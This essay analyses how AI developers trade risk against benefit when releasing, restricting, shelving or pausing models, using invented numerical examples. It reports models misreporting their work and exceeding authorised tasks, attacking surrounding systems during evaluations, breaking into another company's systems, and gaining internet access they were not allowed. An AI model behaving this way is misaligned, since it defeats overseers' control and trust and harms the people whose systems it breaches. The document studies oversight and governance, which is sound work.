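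By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that Astra was Critical. The company could give every customer the full model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. It chose restrictions, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, and more defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said it was releasing Astra because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", though it expected them to also interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work.

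This choice is consistent with a ceiling on risk if the safeguards brought Astra's risk below the limit and full access would have exceeded it. It is consistent with a single exchange rate between risk and benefit if the reduction in risk was worth more than the lost benefit. It is harder to reconcile with strict priority for reducing risk, because holding a model back normally carries less risk than any release. But OpenAI also argued that such models should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. If Astra prevented more catastrophic attacks than it made possible, releasing it could reduce total risk, in which case strict priority would also favour release.

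The published tests do not show how much risk remained. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 per cent. The share that succeeded fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, nearly a fivefold drop. But Astra is also more capable. If each success with it were five times as dangerous as one with Sol, the two changes would roughly cancel out, leaving aside the model's other safeguards.

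In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not say in that post how many tests it ran, so Astra's result is hard to interpret. Even 100 tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

OpenAI also seems to have treated uncertainty about the danger differently from uncertainty about the safeguards. In August, it tightened controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, which is like requiring even a high estimate of the danger to stay within a limit. In September, it went ahead because it believed the safeguards were good enough, which is closer to relying on a best estimate.

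### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

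Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with anything regarding safety and alignment "there's a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A trade-off suggests that enough benefit can make up for a drawback, while a bar suggests a fixed limit. The two phrases are compatible if OpenAI weighed benefits and drawbacks when it set the bar and then applied the bar without weighing them again. They are also compatible if "the bar" was just Jain's name for the point where the drawbacks seemed too great.

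Withholding GPT-6.1 may have sacrificed fairly little benefit, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6.1 would have added 10 units of benefit and 0.1 percentage points of risk. A board with a single exchange rate above 10,000 would withhold it. A board that accepted every rate from 5,000 to 20,000 could not rank the two options and might keep the existing model for that reason. A ceiling on risk could forbid the release, and strict priority for lower risk certainly would.

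OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber functions because relatively few customers need them. GPT-6.1's faults were harder to isolate, since a model can misreport its work or exceed its instructions in almost any task. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models released to users. A fixed ceiling on total harm would also set a higher bar for such models, because a model that performs a thousand times as many tasks has to fail a thousandth as often to cause the same expected number of failures.

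On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safety from training to release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts slower releases in return. Under such a policy, a company may withhold a model for lack of evidence, then release the same model once it has better test results.

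### Mythos, Fable and different access for different users

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that in October he defended the company's record by citing the delay and its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control.

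A company with a ceiling on risk would have waited until Mythos's risk fell below it. One that traded risk against delay at some exchange rate would have stopped waiting once another month of work no longer reduced the risk enough to justify the delay. Either rule could produce a four-month wait, so the dates alone do not show which one Anthropic followed.

Anthropic also releases models in pairs, such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which both came out on 9 November. When a pair is one model under two sets of safeguards, the company does not have to choose a single level of access for everyone.

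The earlier example shows why this is useful. The broad release A has 40 more units of benefit than the restricted release B, and 0.40 percentage points more risk. Suppose full access for vetted security teams accounts for 24 of those units but only 0.01 of those points, and full access for everyone else accounts for the other 16 units and 0.39 points. A new option, E, gives full access to the vetted teams and restricted access to everyone else.

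| Option | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Score at k = 5,000 | Score at k = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, broad release | 100 | 0.5% | 75 | 0 |
| B, restricted release | 60 | 0.1% | 55 | 40 |
| E, full access for vetted teams only | 84 | 0.11% | 78.5 | 62 |
| C, holding back | 0 | 0.02% | −1 | −4 |

The board that could not rank A against B can rank E above both, because E scores higher at every rate in the board's range. But a board with any single rate from about 4,100 to 93,000 would also choose E, as would a board with a ceiling of 0.2 per cent. Only boards with more extreme rates or strict priority would choose something else. The better the extra option is, the less can be inferred from a board's choosing it about how that board compared A and B.

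A restricted release does not show that a developer was unable to rank full release against holding back. A board that cannot rank the two has an obvious reason to look for an option like E. But a board that firmly ranks B above A also has a reason, since E offers 24 more units of benefit than B for very little extra risk.

E is this attractive only if the estimate of its risk is right. If vetting worked much worse than the board thought and E's true risk was 0.4 per cent, E would score 64 at the low rate and 4 at the high one. The board could then not rank E against A or B, leaving it with three unranked options instead of two. Thezvi considers even the best practices that Anthropic aims for badly inadequate. If he is right, developers probably think middle options are safer than they are.

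Limited access can also provide evidence. OpenAI describes how it first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. This use revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Staged access like this mainly helps a board whose ranking of outcomes is incomplete because the board does not know the risks.

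### Pausing and delaying training

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools with internet access, and resumed the work piece by piece under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

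Here too, OpenAI had more than two options. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved research to more secure systems. It said the changes had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the activity it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A different ordering of outcomes would not have corrected that factual mistake.

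One of the new rules covers alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The rule requires stopping when in doubt, however valuable the activity is. It resembles Bewley's inertia assumption, with the stopped state as the status quo. But a short pause loses little, since staff can restart the work later, so even a company with a low exchange rate could adopt this rule.

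On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

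Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Because a safety case considers a run's risks but not its benefits, the requirement would act as a ceiling on risk, provided that somebody decided how much was acceptable.

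Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

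According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment. A delay that changed nothing else would be strictly worse than no delay, as A-minus is worse than A, so the decision makes sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic expected the extra work to reduce the risk.

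The exchange rate we can infer from a delay depends heavily on how much the company expected the delay to reduce the risk. Suppose the delay gives up 5 units of benefit. If the company expected it to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it acted as if its exchange rate were at least 5,000. If it expected a reduction of only 0.001 percentage points, the rate would be at least 500,000. An outsider who knows only that the delay lasted six weeks cannot tell which figure applies.

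Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic waited until it met a fixed standard, regardless of what its rivals did, it would be applying a ceiling on risk. If it accepted slightly weaker security because a rival was about to overtake it, it would be trading risk against another consideration, which might also be safety if the company thought the rival would be less careful.

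### Two readings of the same decisions

Each decision makes sense as a marginal trade, in which a developer gives up some benefit for a risk reduction it values more. Most also make sense as the response of a developer that could not rank its original options.

| Decision | As a trade at the margin | As a response to unranked options | Does strict priority fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | The restrictions cut risk by enough to justify the lost benefit | OpenAI could not rank full release against holding back, and found an option better than both | Only if the release lowers total risk |
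| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The improvement was not worth the added risk | OpenAI could not rank the two versions and stayed with the existing one | Yes |
| Releasing Mythos after four months | The added safety was worth part of the company's lead | Anthropic waited until better safeguards settled the comparison | Only if further waiting would not have lowered the risk |
| Pausing or delaying training for a limited time | Better security was worth the delay | The company stopped until it knew enough to rank going ahead against stopping | Only if a longer pause would not have lowered the risk |

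A ceiling also fits every row if its limit is set in the right place. Strict priority fits more rows than one might expect because of competition. According to The Next Web, Anthropic defended weakening its pause pledge by arguing that stopping alone makes the world less safe. By that reasoning, even a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe might resume training after two weeks.

Both companies give AI's benefits as a reason to build it, which is some evidence against strict priority. Their statements are less helpful for distinguishing a ceiling from a trade-off. OpenAI's phrase about safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk could describe either.

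### Costs that may not be costs

A choice reveals an exchange rate only if the company gave something up. With GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and commercial reasons may both have favored shelving the release. OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less help from people. Customers who hand over such tasks want accurate reports of what the model did. A company that gave no weight to catastrophe could therefore also have shelved the model because it was not a good enough product.

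The timing of Anthropic's announcement raises a similar question. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October, among the risks to investors in a document filed before the offering.

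Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. It also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. If a reputation for caution attracts customers, staff or investors, a delay might both reduce risk and benefit the company. The delay would then dominate an immediate start from the company's point of view, and choosing it would not show how the company trades profit against risk.

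None of this shows that the stated reasons were insincere. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that it sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. Those circumstances could include the threat of lawsuits or new regulation, particularly after the summer's break-ins.

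The rejected options are also mostly unknown. OpenAI made clear in its announcement that it had considered and rejected an ordinary October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether the company also considered releasing the model to a few closely monitored customers. If it rejected that option, it was more cautious than if it never thought of it.

### What a developer would have to publish

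To show which ordering it used, a developer would have to record what would have changed its decision. Two answers would be especially useful: whether it would have released the model with a far larger benefit and the same risk, and whether it would have done so with a slightly lower risk and the same benefit. For GPT-6.1 Astra, these answers would distinguish between four explanations.

| Why the company withheld the model | A far larger benefit | Slightly less risk |
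|---|---|---|
| The risk was just above a ceiling | Still withhold | Release |
| Release was narrowly worse at a single exchange rate | Release | Release |
| The options were unranked, and it kept the existing model | Release | Still withhold |
| Avoiding catastrophe has strict priority | Still withhold | Still withhold |

The third row follows from the small-improvement argument. With the invented figures for GPT-6.1 and rates from 5,000 to 20,000, the added risk would have to fall by half before release was at least as good as withholding at every rate. But a single rate of 20,000 would produce the same two answers, because release would then be clearly worse. To distinguish these cases, the company would also have to record whether its decision-makers judged withholding to be better or only failed to agree that release was better.

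A company could easily invent such answers afterwards. They would be more credible if the company wrote them down before seeing the final test results, along with the options it was considering, its estimates of each option's risk and benefit, and any risk limit it meant to apply. It would also have to specify which risk estimate must fall below the limit, and report the number of tests behind each failure rate.

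Some of this information would help attackers or competitors, so a developer has legitimate reasons not to publish all of it. Outside evaluators could instead examine a dated, confidential record and check whether the developer had followed it. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. They would be well placed to do this if they could see the rejected options as well as the chosen one.
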